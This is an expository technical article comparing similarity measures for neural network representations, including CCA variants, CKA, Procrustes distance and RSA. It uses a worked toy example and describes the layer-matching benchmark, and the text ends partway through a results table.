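# Evaluating similarity measures for neural network representations: intuitive tests and quantitative benchmarks

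## What similarity measures compare and how they are computed

A representational similarity measure takes the internal activations of two neural networks on the same inputs and returns one number that measures how similar they are. Researchers use these measures to track how a network changes during training, to study the effects of extra width or depth, and to compare artificial networks with brain recordings. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty such measures.

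The measures often disagree. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Under projection-weighted CCA, the seventh layer of one network was closer to all the other layers of that network than to the seventh layer of the other network. Under CKA, it was closer to the other network's seventh layer than to layers three steps up or down in its own network.

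Researchers have no agreed external standard for deciding which similarity measure gives the right answer. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, write that researchers have had to judge a measure by comparing it with other measures, by its own stability, or by its response to disturbances whose importance was argued for rather than observed. They consider the choice of measure still open after a decade. Part of the difficulty is that the measures quantify different things. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, stress that each measure rests on its own assumptions about which differences are irrelevant, so two measures can lead to qualitatively different conclusions about the same systems.

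### The representation matrix

The representation of a layer with $p_1$ neurons on a fixed set of $n$ inputs is a matrix $X$ of activations, with $n$ rows and $p_1$ columns. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. A layer with $p_2$ neurons in a second network, run on the same inputs, has a representation $Y$ with $n$ rows and $p_2$ columns. The formulas below assume that $p_1 \le p_2$.

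Convolutional layers need an extra step because each channel produces an activation at every position in the image. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to flatten these activations into a matrix. When comparing the same layer in two networks, each position can be treated as a separate input, which gives one column per channel. When the layers differ, their positions no longer correspond, so each combination of position and channel is treated as a separate neuron, with its own column. The matrix can then easily have more columns than rows.

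Each row of $X$ corresponds to the same row of $Y$ because both come from the same input, but the columns have no such correspondence. Reordering the neurons of a layer, along with the weights attached to them, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so neuron 5 in one network has no reason to resemble neuron 5 in another. There may also be no one-to-one pairing between the neurons of the two networks. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks from different seeds on a toy regression task and plotted the most active neurons of each. The plots looked unrelated, but suitable weighted sums of neurons gave curves that were nearly identical in the two networks, apart from their sign. Subtracting $Y$ from $X$ entry by entry would therefore mostly measure arbitrary differences in how the neurons are ordered, even when the layers have the same width.

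Two preparatory steps are standard. Centring subtracts each neuron's mean activation over the inputs, so that a constant offset has no effect. Scaling divides the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm $\|X\|_F$, the square root of the sum of squared entries, so that the overall size of the activations does not affect the comparison.

The following invented example has four inputs and two neurons per network. The columns already have mean zero.

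| Input | Network A, neuron 1 | Network A, neuron 2 | Network B, neuron 1 | Network B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| White cat | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Black dog | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| White dog | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Network A separates cats from dogs strongly (±2) and black from white weakly (±1). Network B separates colour strongly and species weakly. Both networks therefore encode the species and colour of every input, but at different strengths. $X$ denotes the matrix of network A and $Y$ the matrix of network B.

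All of these numbers depend on which inputs the researcher chose. Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much this choice can matter for speech, using RSA (described below) to compare representations with the known acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages. The gap they wanted to measure, between trained models and simple spectral features, was 0.0545. Varying which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed the gap by 0.146 on average.

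### Linear regression and canonical correlation

One way round the missing pairing is to let weighted sums of neurons stand in for single neurons. In the linear regression fit, one predicts each neuron of $X$ from all the neurons of $Y$ and reports the share of variance that the predictions explain. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write it as

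$$R^2_{\mathrm{LR}} = 1 - \frac{\min_B \|X - YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2},$$

where $B$ ranges over all matrices of weights. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on direction: a wide layer may predict a narrow one perfectly while the narrow one misses much of what the wide one contains. In the example, A's species neuron is exactly twice B's second neuron, and A's colour neuron is half of B's first. The fit is perfect both ways, so the score is 1.

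Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two sides alike. One looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ and a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ whose values over the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is $\rho_1$. The next pair of sums must again correlate as strongly as possible, but each sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier one on its own side, and this gives $\rho_2$. The procedure continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. Mean CCA is the plain average

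$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i .$$

Some papers average the squares $\rho_i^2$ instead.

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) describes the usual calculation, which finds all the pairs together. One first transforms each representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then computes the matrix of covariances between the two representations. The singular values of this matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes, are the canonical correlations. Equalising the variances removes the information about which directions originally had higher variance. In the example, species in A pairs with species in B, and colour with colour. Both correlations equal 1, so mean CCA is 1.

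SVCCA and PWCCA bring some of that record back. SVCCA relies on principal components. The first principal component of a representation is the direction along which its rows spread most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on, each carrying a share of the total variance. Raghu and colleagues keep as many leading components of each representation as it takes to explain 99% of the variance, on the ground that many of the low-variance directions are mainly noise. They then run CCA on what remains and average the correlations:

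$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{SVCCA}} = \frac{1}{\min(m_1, m_2)}\sum_i \rho_i ,$$

with $m_1$ and $m_2$ the numbers of components kept.

The choice of variance threshold can determine the SVCCA score. In each network of the example, the strong neuron accounts for 80% of the variance and the weak one for 20%. A threshold of 99% keeps both neurons, and SVCCA is 1. A threshold of 75% keeps only the species neuron in A and the colour neuron in B. These are uncorrelated over the four inputs, so SVCCA falls to 0.

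PWCCA, the projection-weighted form, discards nothing and replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Morcos and colleagues proposed

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle| ,$$

where $x_j$ is the column of neuron $j$ in $X$, and $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum that CCA produced from $X$, scaled to length one. The weight $\alpha_i$ is large when that sum accounts for much of what the original neurons do. Because the weights come from $X$ alone, exchanging the two networks can change the score. In a toy comparison of two networks with some shared and some unshared dimensions, Morcos and colleagues found that the plain mean increasingly understated the shared part as the unshared dimensions came to dominate. SVCCA did better than the plain mean, and PWCCA stayed largely steady.

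PWCCA is also closely related to linear regression. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the correlations and the inner products in its formula gives $R^2_{\mathrm{LR}}$. In the cats and dogs example, every correlation is 1, so PWCCA is 1 regardless of the weights.

### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares representations without matching neurons. It computes, for each network separately, the similarity between the representations of every pair of inputs, and then compares the two resulting tables. For $n$ inputs, both tables are $n \times n$ regardless of layer width, and corresponding entries refer to the same pair of inputs.

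In linear CKA the similarity of two inputs is the inner product of their rows: multiply the activations neuron by neuron and add up. The full table is $XX^{\mathsf T}$ for one network and $YY^{\mathsf T}$ for the other. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and summing gives the same number as $\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2$, so that Kornblith and colleagues can write the measure compactly:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}.$$

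The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. Geometrically, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is flattened into a single long vector. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) also gives this interpretation.

For the example, begin with the black cat. In network A its inner products with the black cat, white cat, black dog and white dog are 5, 3, −3 and −5. In network B they are 5, −3, 3 and −5. Multiplying entry by entry gives 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32. The other three rows give 32 as well, so the numerator is 4 × 32 = 128. The squares in any row of either table add up to 25 + 9 + 9 + 25 = 68, or 272 for a whole table. The denominator is therefore √272 × √272 = 272, and

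$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{128}{272} \approx 0.47 .$$

CCA gave a perfect score to the same matrices. To explain the difference, Kornblith and colleagues rewrite both measures in terms of principal components. Let $u_i$ be the pattern over the inputs, scaled to length one, that belongs to the $i$-th component of $X$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the sum of squares that this component carries. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the corresponding pattern and sum of squares for the $j$-th component of $Y$. The overlap between two patterns is $o_{ij} = \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2$. Then

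$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j} o_{ij}, \qquad
\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,o_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2\;\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

Here $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ is the mean of the squared correlations. Both formulas add up the overlaps between components, but in CKA each overlap counts in proportion to the variance on both sides. The species pattern has weight 16 in network A and 4 in network B, and the colour pattern has 4 and 16. The numerator is 16 × 4 + 4 × 16 = 128, as before. Had the strong pattern been the same in both networks, it would have been 16 × 16 + 4 × 4 = 272 and the score 1.

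Other versions of CKA replace the inner product with another kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two inputs. Kornblith and colleagues tried the RBF kernel, whose adjustable width sets how much small distances count relative to large ones, and got results similar to those with the inner product in most of their experiments. There are also corrected estimators for use with few inputs.

### Procrustes distance

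Procrustes distance returns to matching neurons, but with a much stricter rule than regression or CCA. One may rotate or reflect the representation as a whole, and may not stretch it. The distance is whatever mismatch remains after the best such move:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^{\mathsf T}Q = I}\|XQ - Y\|_F = \left(\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_*\right)^{1/2}.$$

The condition $Q^{\mathsf T}Q = I$ restricts $Q$ to rotations and reflections. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If $X^{\mathsf T}Y = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$ is the singular value decomposition, then the best $Q$ is $UV^{\mathsf T}$. For layers of unequal width, Wu and colleagues pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros.

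For the cats and dogs the calculation is short. The squared entries of each matrix add up to 4 × (4 + 1) = 20. The matrix of inner products between the neurons of B and the neurons of A is

$$Y^{\mathsf T}X = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 8\\ 8 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 8 and 8, so the squared distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 16 = 8. The best move simply swaps A's two neurons. Afterwards the black cat sits at (1, 2) in network A and at (2, 1) in network B, one unit off on each axis, and the other three inputs miss by the same amount, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 again. Scaling both matrices to unit norm divides the squared distance by 20:

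$$d^2 = \frac{8}{20} = 0.4, \qquad d \approx 0.63 .$$

For matrices of unit norm, the squared distance lies between 0 and 2. Ding and colleagues report the squared distance, which ranks pairs of representations in the same order as $d$. Of the two, only $d$ is a metric, which means, among other things, that the distance between two representations never exceeds the sum of their distances to a third. Linear CKA and RSA are not metrics.

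The matrix $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ appears in both CKA and Procrustes distance. The numerator of CKA is the sum of its squared singular values, while the Procrustes formula uses the sum of the singular values themselves. Squaring gives the largest ones more weight, so CKA depends more heavily than Procrustes distance does on the few strongest directions that two networks share.

### Pairwise distances and nearest neighbours

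Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008 to compare measurements that have no common units. Like CKA, RSA works with pairs of inputs. It computes a dissimilarity for every pair within each network, lists the $n(n-1)/2$ values for each, and correlates the two lists. The user chooses both the dissimilarity and the correlation, which is usually Spearman's rho. Spearman's rho replaces the values with their ranks, so only the order of the distances matters. For the cats and dogs, RSA with Euclidean distances gives 0.5. Wu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that RSA and CKA become equivalent when RSA includes a suitable centring step.

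Nearest-neighbour overlap uses even less of the geometry. For each input, it takes the $k$ closest inputs in each network and divides the number that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one. The score is the average of this ratio over all inputs. With $k = 1$, the example scores 0 because the closest input to the black cat is the white cat in network A but the black dog in network B, and the neighbours of the other three inputs differ in the same way.

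### Which differences each measure ignores

A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to either representation leaves the score unchanged. Three kinds of transformation matter most for the measures above. A rotation or reflection replaces $X$ by $XU$, where $U^{\mathsf T}U = I$, and preserves all distances and angles between inputs. Reordering the neurons is a special case. A uniform rescaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number, which preserves angles and multiplies all distances by that number. An invertible linear map replaces $X$ by $XA$, where $A$ is any matrix that has an inverse. It can stretch one direction and shrink another, so it generally preserves neither distances nor angles, though the inverse map recovers the original representation.

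Networks A and B differ by an invertible linear map, since

$$Y = X\begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

No rotation turns one representation into the other, even when combined with uniform rescaling. The table lists the measures' invariances alongside their scores for this pair. The invariances are based on the formulas and on the overviews in Kornblith and colleagues and in Klabunde and colleagues.

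| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression fit | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores only in the predicting representation | 1 |
| Mean CCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% threshold | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores only if the same directions survive the cut | 1 |
| PWCCA | Responds in general | Ignores | Responds in general | 1 |
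| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Responds | 0.47 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance and Spearman's rho | Ignores | Ignores | Responds | 0.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, cosine similarity, $k = 1$ | Ignores | Ignores | Responds | 0 |
| Procrustes distance | Ignores | Ignores only after scaling to unit norm | Responds | 0.63 (a distance) |

The entry for PWCCA follows from its weights, which are sums of absolute values over neurons. Rotating the first representation changes these sums, but reordering its neurons does not. The entries for RSA apply to Euclidean distance and can differ for other dissimilarities. For example, correlation across neurons is not invariant to rotation.

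A similarity measure cannot detect differences to which it is invariant. Mean CCA, for example, cannot detect that networks A and B give species and colour opposite priority, because an invertible linear map removes that difference. Whether a measure should detect it is debatable, and the next section discusses this question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly cautions that a rise in one score does not by itself show that models are converging in every aspect of their representational geometry.

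### Probing accuracy and rank correlation

To test similarity measures, researchers need some fact about a representation that they can establish without a similarity score. A common choice is probing accuracy. They freeze the network, train a simple classifier on the rows of $X$ to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is favourable or unfavourable, and record how often it is right. High accuracy shows that a simple rule can predict the label from the representation. Two representations can have equal probing accuracy but very different shapes. For example, a linear classifier can recover both species and colour without error from either network A or network B, although the CKA between them is only 0.47.

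According to Klabunde and colleagues, if two networks produce different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone accounts for the difference. Their representations can also differ when their outputs are similar.

Probing accuracy and a similarity score have different units, so tests usually compare orderings, checking whether the pairs of representations that a measure places furthest apart also differ most in accuracy. Rank correlation measures the agreement between two orderings on a scale from −1, for exact reversal, to 1, for identical order. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two orderings place in the same order minus the share that they place in opposite order.

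## How papers argue for a measure from the properties it should have

Similarity between representations has no agreed definition, so papers that propose a measure usually start from properties that a good measure should have. Kornblith and colleagues call the problem ill-defined because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a measure should focus on. In *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) list some of the possible aspects: two models can differ in accuracy, robustness to altered inputs, reliance on texture or shape, or training data.

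Most of the proposed properties are invariances. Each invariance makes a measure ignore some differences between representations, so *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) describes an invariance as "a design choice with a cost".

### Matching individual neurons

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) allowed only a reordering of the neurons when comparing networks. They trained four networks from different seeds on the ImageNet photo collection, using a variant of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. All four reached an accuracy between 58.6% and 58.9%. They then correlated every neuron in a layer of one network with every neuron in the same layer of another, and matched the neurons in two ways. One-to-one matching gives each neuron a different partner and maximises the sum of the correlations. Semi-matching pairs each neuron with the one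 it correlates with most, even if several neurons share that partner.

In the first convolutional layer, 17% of the neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers and fell to 75% in the fifth.

A neuron in one network may have no counterpart in another even when both networks represent the same feature. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to cover human faces and another only five, which would leave the sixth neuron paired with an almost unrelated one. They therefore relaxed the criterion and predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons was enough to predict each neuron, and the penalty raised the prediction error only from 0.372 to 0.392. In the three deepest convolutional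 layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons they could not fully explain.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) extended the criterion to groups of neurons. Two groups match if each neuron in either group is approximately a weighted sum of the neurons in the other. If many neurons match one to one, the networks are very similar at the level of neurons. If every match that cannot be split into smaller matches involves large groups, the networks differ, at least in detail.

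Both criteria assume that individual neurons are meaningful units. If a network spreads each feature over many neurons, a poor match may reflect only a different choice of axes.

### Invariance to invertible linear maps

Raghu and colleagues treat a layer as the space of all weighted sums of its neurons' activation patterns, instead of favoring individual neurons. They regard CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps as an advantage because it lets them compare networks that have no natural alignment.

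They supported this view with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. When they restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the 25 leading directions found by SVCCA, the network was nearly as accurate as with the whole layer, without retraining. Subsets of neurons chosen at random or by highest activation had to be far larger to do as well. This favours comparing directions rather than neurons, but it does not show that the scale of each direction is irrelevant.

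The main argument for ignoring scale concerns the next layer. Suppose that the next layer multiplies the activations $X$ by a weight matrix $W$. If an invertible matrix $A$ transforms the activations, the inverse matrix can transform the weights to compensate:

$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW .$$

The next layer receives the same values, so the network's output does not change. In the cats and dogs example, the next layer can compute species from network A with a weight of 1 on neuron 1 and 0 on neuron 2. In network B, weights of 0 and 2 give the same values. Morcos and colleagues also consider the invariance especially suitable for neural networks, because activations typically pass through such a map before later use.

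The algebra shows that two networks can compute the same function even when their representations differ by an arbitrary invertible map, but not that training ever produces such a pair. Many real layers also cannot realise every such map, because they end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and $XA$ generally contains negative values.

### Separating signal from noise

A completely invariant measure gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as the direction with the most. Raghu and colleagues illustrate this with three layers. Layer A has 50 useful directions. Layer B has the same 50 plus 150 directions of noise, and layer C has the same 50 plus 150 other useful directions. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations between A and B and 50 between A and C, even though A has all the useful directions in B but lacks most of those in C.

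Removing weak directions first, as SVCCA does, would leave B with 50 directions and C with 200. The SVCCA average would still be 1 for both pairs, because it divides by the smaller number of directions, so the difference would show only in how many directions survive. When both layers contain noise, removing weak directions can raise the score. Two layers that share 50 directions and have 150 unrelated noise directions each get a mean CCA of 50/200 = 0.25, which rises to 1 if the cut removes all the noise. In both cases, the noise must have low variance for SVCCA to remove it.

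With this cut, SVCCA also loses the invariance that motivated CCA. Raghu and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel. Under SVCCA, such layers were nearly, but not exactly, identical to the layers before them, because the rescaling changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

Morcos and colleagues looked for noise during training. They compared a layer at various times with its final state and found that many canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. They then compared the layer early in training with the same layer halfway through, and followed the 100 directions that agreed best, which remained stable, and the 100 that agreed worst, which kept varying. They concluded that the unstable directions are probably noise that the network does not need.

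PWCCA weights directions by their share of the neurons' activity, however, rather than by their stability. Morcos and colleagues hypothesize that directions with a larger share are more important. The experiment supports the claim that some directions are dispensable more directly than it supports this way of finding them. The weights also remove the full linear invariance that they had given as a reason for using CCA.

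### Invariance to rotation and uniform scaling only

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should ignore rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. They think it should respond to other linear maps, mainly because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is sensitive to the scale of directions.

A linear model shows why. Let $w$ be a vector of weights, $t$ the target values and $r = Xw - t$ the errors. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size $\eta$, turns the errors into

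$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - \eta XX^{\mathsf T})\,r .$$

If the model receives $XA$ instead of $X$, the matrix $XAA^{\mathsf T}X^{\mathsf T}$ replaces $XX^{\mathsf T}$. The two matrices are equal for every $X$ if $AA^{\mathsf T} = I$, which is the condition for $A$ to be a rotation or reflection. A general invertible map changes how the model learns, even when the initial predictions are the same.

In network A of the cats and dogs example, the species pattern has weight 16 and the colour pattern has weight 4. With $\eta = 0.05$, one step multiplies an error in predicting species by $1 - 0.05 \times 16 = 0.2$ and an error in predicting colour by $1 - 0.05 \times 4 = 0.8$. The factors are reversed in network B, so a model trained on A learns species faster and a model trained on B learns colour faster, although both can eventually learn either without error. Kornblith and colleagues add that scale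 can also affect the solution a model reaches if training stops early or if the model has more parameters than it needs.

They also argue that scale is consistent across networks. They plotted the CIFAR-10 test images along the first two principal components of a layer in each of two networks trained from different seeds, and the plots looked alike. Distances between inputs depend mainly on the large components, so the distances are also similar across networks. An invariant measure discards this information and scores networks that agree only in their large components the same as networks that agree only in their small ones.

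Another reason to want invariance to rotations and reflections is that it includes invariance to the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. But a measure that is also invariant to rescaling each neuron separately must be invariant to every invertible linear map, because the singular value decomposition breaks any such map into a rotation or reflection, a rescaling of each axis, and another rotation or reflection.

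The next-layer argument is about what a trained network computes, while the gradient-descent argument is about how a network learns. Large components are consistent across seeds, which is a reason to take scale into account but does not determine how much it should count. CKA weights directions by their variance, and Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings may suit some settings better.

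### A limit on linearly invariant measures

Kornblith and colleagues also prove that linear invariance makes a measure useless when there are too few inputs. Their Theorem 1 concerns two representations $X$ and $Y$, each with $n$ inputs and $p$ neurons, where both matrices have rank $n$. This means that no input's row of activations is a weighted sum of the other rows, which is possible only if $p \ge n$. Suppose that a measure $s$ is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument. Then, for every representation $Z$ of the same inputs,

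$$s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).$$

The proof constructs an invertible map that turns $X$ into $Y$:

1. The $n$ rows of $X$ are linearly independent vectors with $p$ entries. Adding $p - n$ suitable rows below them gives a square, invertible matrix $X'$. The same procedure turns $Y$ into an invertible matrix $Y'$.
2. Define $A = X'^{-1}Y'$. This matrix is invertible because it is the product of two invertible matrices.
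3. By construction, $X'A = Y'$. The first $n$ rows of this equation state that $XA = Y$.
4. Invariance gives $s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z)$, and the right-hand side is $s(Y, Z)$.

Setting $Z = Y$ gives $s(X, Y) = s(Y, Y)$, so $X$ gets the same similarity score with $Y$ as $Y$ gets with itself, whatever the two representations contain.

Centring makes each neuron's activations sum to zero, which limits the rank to $n - 1$, so the same result holds for centred representations of that rank. For example, with four inputs, the mean CCA between any two networks is 1 if each has three neurons whose centred activations are linearly independent, even if those activations are random. PWCCA also gives 1 here because it averages the same perfect correlations, even though it is not fully invariant.

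This limit matters because some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has examples, but it does not settle the dispute when inputs greatly outnumber neurons. Rotation-invariant measures can also depend on the number of inputs. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) found that a rotation-invariant distance between flattened convolutional layers was still rising when they used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

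### The axioms of a metric

Williams and colleagues wanted to compare thousands of networks at once, and therefore asked for a distance that works with standard methods for grouping and classifying data. A metric $d$ must satisfy three conditions:

- **Equivalence:** $d(X,Y) = 0$ exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are equivalent, for instance when they differ only by a rotation.
- **Symmetry:** $d(X,Y) = d(Y,X)$.
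- **Triangle inequality:** $d(X,Y) \le d(X,Z) + d(Z,Y)$.

Linear regression is not symmetric. The usual measures based on CCA, CKA and RSA are symmetric but violate the triangle inequality, so two representations can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. Clustering may then group two dissimilar networks because each resembles a third.

Subtracting the mean canonical correlation from 1 gives a distance that can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose that $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are single-neuron representations, and that the correlation is 0.87 between $X$ and $Z$, 0.87 between $Z$ and $Y$, and 0.5 between $X$ and $Y$. The distances are then 0.13, 0.13 and 0.5, and 0.5 is greater than 0.13 + 0.13. Williams and colleagues instead take the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation, which converts it to an angle. The distances become 30°, 30° and 60°, which satisfy the inequality.

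Their general construction chooses a set $\mathcal G$ of allowed transformations and measures the mismatch that remains after the best one:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{T \in \mathcal G}\|X - YT\|_F .$$

The set must be a group, which means that it contains the inverse of each transformation and the combination of any two. Each transformation must also preserve distances. Let $T$ be the best transformation of $Z$ onto $X$, and $S$ the best transformation of $Y$ onto $Z$. The triangle inequality follows in one line:

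$$\|X - YST\|_F \le \|X - ZT\|_F + \|ZT - YST\|_F = d(X,Z) + d(Z,Y).$$

The final equality holds because $T$ preserves distances. Since $ST$ belongs to the group, $d(X,Y)$ cannot exceed the left-hand side.

These axioms do not determine which invariance is right. The result is a strict one-to-one matching distance if $\mathcal G$ contains only reorderings of neurons, and Procrustes distance if it contains all rotations and reflections. Equalising the variance of all directions beforehand gives a metric that is unaffected by invertible linear maps. Even a distance that is 0 for equivalent representations and 1 for all others satisfies the axioms, although it does not measure degrees of similarity.

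*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) rewrites shape distances in terms of covariance matrices. The distances still satisfy the triangle inequality, and they can be computed between representations with different numbers of dimensions without padding the smaller one with zeros.

### Measures derived from decoding

Another approach compares representations by what a linear decoder, like those used in probing, can predict from them. Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, define a family of distances based on regularised linear prediction, which penalises large weights. A small GULP distance guarantees that two representations perform similarly on all prediction tasks of this kind. GULP also satisfies the triangle inequality and is invariant to rotation. In the paper's experiments, it distinguished families of architectures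 and captured how well representations generalised on linear tasks.

The penalty links decoding to the dispute over scale. Without it, a decoder can compensate for any invertible map by changing its weights, but the penalty discourages the large weights that weak directions require. To predict colour as ±1, for example, a decoder needs a weight of 1 on the colour neuron of network A, but only 0.5 on the colour neuron of network B.

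Kornblith and colleagues had already described a version of CCA with such a penalty, of strength $\kappa$. It replaces the weight $\lambda$ of each principal component in the CKA formula with $\lambda/(\lambda + \kappa)$. For the cats and dogs, the weights 16 and 4 give the following scores:

| Penalty $\kappa$ | Weight of the strong pattern | Weight of the weak pattern | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
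| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Towards infinity | Proportional to 16 | Proportional to 4 | 0.47 |

For layers of equal width, the score without a penalty is the mean squared canonical correlation, and a very large penalty gives CKA. Kornblith and colleagues did not recommend penalties between these extremes, because choosing one takes a lot of work and makes the meaning of similarity more ambiguous.

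Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that several popular measures equal an average similarity, or an average distance, between decoders' outputs. The measures differ in how they penalise the decoders' weights. The average is taken over many possible decoding targets, whose values for different inputs are assumed to be uncorrelated and to have equal variance, so dividing images into cats and dogs counts no more than labelling them arbitrarily. The result gives existing scores a concrete meaning, but a researcher who cares about particular tasks may need a different average. Harvey and colleagues suggest modifying the assumption in future work, and leave open how the scores behave when a small sample of inputs is used to represent a larger population.

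### Incompatible criteria

In 2021, Ding and colleagues complained that researchers often design measures to meet "different and incompatible intuitive desiderata", such as one-to-one or few-to-one matching of neurons. Desiderata about scale conflict just as directly, since no measure can both ignore every invertible linear map and register the difference between networks A and B. Ding and colleagues warned that relying on intuition gives researchers too much freedom in choosing a measure, and called for formal criteria.

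In *ReSi*, Klabunde and colleagues repeated the complaint that researchers have often proposed measures ad hoc, together with new quality criteria, while ignoring the criteria of earlier work. Before then, comparisons had covered only the few most popular measures.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, regardless of geometry. Networks A and B meet this condition because each identifies all four animals. Any two layers of the same network also meet it if every layer is invertible. Kornblith and colleagues had rejected mutual information, a standard measure of shared information, partly because it cannot distinguish the layers of such a network.

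## The layer-matching test of 2019

The invariance arguments don't settle whether to use CCA or CKA, so Kornblith and colleagues added an empirical check. They trained networks with the same architecture from different random seeds. For each layer of one network, they used each similarity measure to find the most similar layer in another. They expected this to be the layer in the same position, so a measure fails the check if it often gives a different layer the highest similarity.

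Earlier results had cast doubt on that expectation. In 2018, *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* reported that convolutional layers from different seeds were less similar than researchers generally expected. Its conclusion left open whether the networks had really learned different representations or the matching criterion was flawed. Kornblith and colleagues assumed that corresponding layers are similar and so counted a mismatch as a failure of the measure.

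### Design and results

The main experiment used ten copies of Tiny-10, a small network that classifies CIFAR-10 images with an average accuracy of 89.4%. Tiny-10 has eight convolutional layers, a layer that averages each channel over all positions, and a final layer that outputs logits, the raw scores for the ten classes. Kornblith and colleagues excluded the logits, which left nine layers.

For each pair of networks, the test computes the similarity of every layer in one to every layer in the other. For example, layer 4 is matched correctly if it scores 0.80 with the other network's layer 4 and at most 0.78 with any of that network's other layers. Ten networks form 90 ordered pairs, and each pair has nine layers to match, so there are 810 matches to make. Random guessing would get 11.1% of them right. PWCCA and linear regression are not symmetric, so the test adds their scores from both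 directions.

The table gives the percentage of correct matches for Tiny-10, along with results for a Transformer from the same paper. Bandwidths for the Gaussian (RBF) kernel are fractions of the median distance between inputs.

| Measure | Tiny-10 | Transformer, after normalisation | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After residual addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
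| CCA, mean of squares | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean of squares | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
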